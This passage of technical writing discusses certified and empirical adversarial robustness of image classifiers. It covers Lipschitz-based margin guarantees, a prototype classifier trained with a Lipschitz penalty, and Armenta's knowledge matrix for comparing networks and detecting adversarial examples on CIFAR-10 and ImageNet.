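In the worst case, the highest logit falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount. If the logits are 1.3 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and less for every other class, then the gap between the top two is $m = 0.5$, and no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.35 can change the label. The calculation requires one pass through the network and no attack.

The condition has to hold for each pair of logits together. If it holds only for each logit separately, one logit could fall by $\|\delta\|$ while the other rises by $\|\delta\|$, which reduces the guarantee to $m/2$, or 0.25 in this example.

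Latent margins can be compared across networks without further correction only when each feature extractor has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The latent margin is then a guaranteed input margin, in pixel units. If the head's weight vectors are orthogonal unit vectors, any two are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the latent margin is $m/\sqrt{2}$, where $m$ is the gap between the two largest logits. Stretching the embedding tenfold would increase the latent margin but break the limit on the Lipschitz constant.

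The comparison is between guarantees, however, and the network with the larger guarantee isn't always the more robust one.

An L2 guarantee is also of little use for judging robustness under the usual L-infinity limit. Changing each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255 can produce a change with an L2 norm of 1.74, so a network that can't stretch distances would need a logit margin of at least 2.46 for the guarantee to cover every such change.

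Certified accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly with a proof of robustness, remains far below the best accuracy under attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy in the 2026 verification competition was 35.49%, less than half the leading network's accuracy under attack. A program computed the certified figure by analysing a finished network, rather than by using a Lipschitz limit built into the network's design.

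Encouraging a small Lipschitz constant during training is easier than building one into the network, but doesn't give the same guarantee. In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen add a penalty whenever an image and a randomly perturbed copy are further apart in the embedding than in the pixels. Their classifier learns one prototype per class and gives each image the label of the prototype nearest its embedding. It resisted FGSM better than three alternatives on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about 70% on both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset.

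But the penalty applies only to random directions, so it doesn't limit the worst case, and FGSM is a weak test of the worst case.

### Comparing what two networks compute

The knowledge matrix, which Armenta used to compare attacks, can also be used to compare two networks on the same image without using their embeddings. It has one row per class, and each row splits that class's logit into contributions from the pixel values and the biases. In a ReLU network, these contributions come from the linear formula that holds within the image's linear patch.

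Suppose an image has two pixel values, 3 and 1, and a class's logit near that image is $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$. The row for that class is $(6, -1, 0.5)$, and its entries add up to the logit, 5.5.

The size of the matrix depends only on the number of classes and pixel values. It is 10 by 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 1,000 by 150,529 for the ImageNet networks in Armenta's study, whether the embedding has 1,024 numbers or 2,048. Rescaling the neurons as in Armenta's earlier experiment doesn't change the matrix, because it doesn't change the function the network computes.

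Armenta compared ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet on 25,000 ImageNet images. For each image and pair of networks, the distance is the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the two networks' matrices. The table lists the average distance alongside two measures of embedding similarity, CKA and RSA. RSA checks whether two embeddings rank the distances between images in the same order.

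| Pair of networks | Knowledge-matrix distance | CKA similarity | RSA similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.0107 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 | 0.0169 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet | 0.0180 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The measures give opposite rankings. The two networks with the closest knowledge matrices have the least similar embeddings, and the two with the most distant matrices have the most similar embeddings. Armenta claims only that the matrix allows a comparison for each image without alignment, not that it gives the better ranking.

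The matrix also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 4 multiplies every entry of its matrix by 4, although no label or input margin changes. A large distance between two networks may therefore reflect a difference in confidence.

The distance also does not measure robustness, because it compares how two networks use the pixels of one unaltered image and does not measure how far that image is from a decision boundary. One could instead measure how far an attack moves the matrix within a single network, but almost all of that movement has no effect on the logits. In the three ImageNet networks, the median share of the squared distance that affected the logits was at most about 1.5 millionths for each network and attack.

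Armenta also tried to use the matrix to find small changes to an image that would alter its label. The linear formula for an image predicts how the logits will respond to a change in the pixels, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change that should give another class the highest logit. In 54 attempts on the three networks, the network's actual output label never changed. Each time, the required change was so large that it moved the image out of the linear region where the formula applies.

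The matrix also takes a lot of computation and memory. Computing it requires one backward pass per class, and a single ImageNet matrix has about 150 million entries, or 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Armenta's software doesn't yet support the attention layers used in transformers.

The embedding works better than the knowledge matrix for detecting adversarial examples. Armenta fitted six standard detectors to unaltered images on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them against 16 attacks. Each detector was tried separately with the embedding, the activations of all hidden layers and the knowledge matrix. Five of the six detectors did better with the embedding than with the matrix, and the sixth was close to chance with both.

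The best detector for each attack rated an attacked image as more suspicious than an unaltered one 91.8% of the time on average when it used the embedding, and 79.8% when it used the matrix. The embedding did better for all 16 attacks. Its arbitrary scale does not matter here, because each detector learns what is normal for one network and never compares distances across networks.
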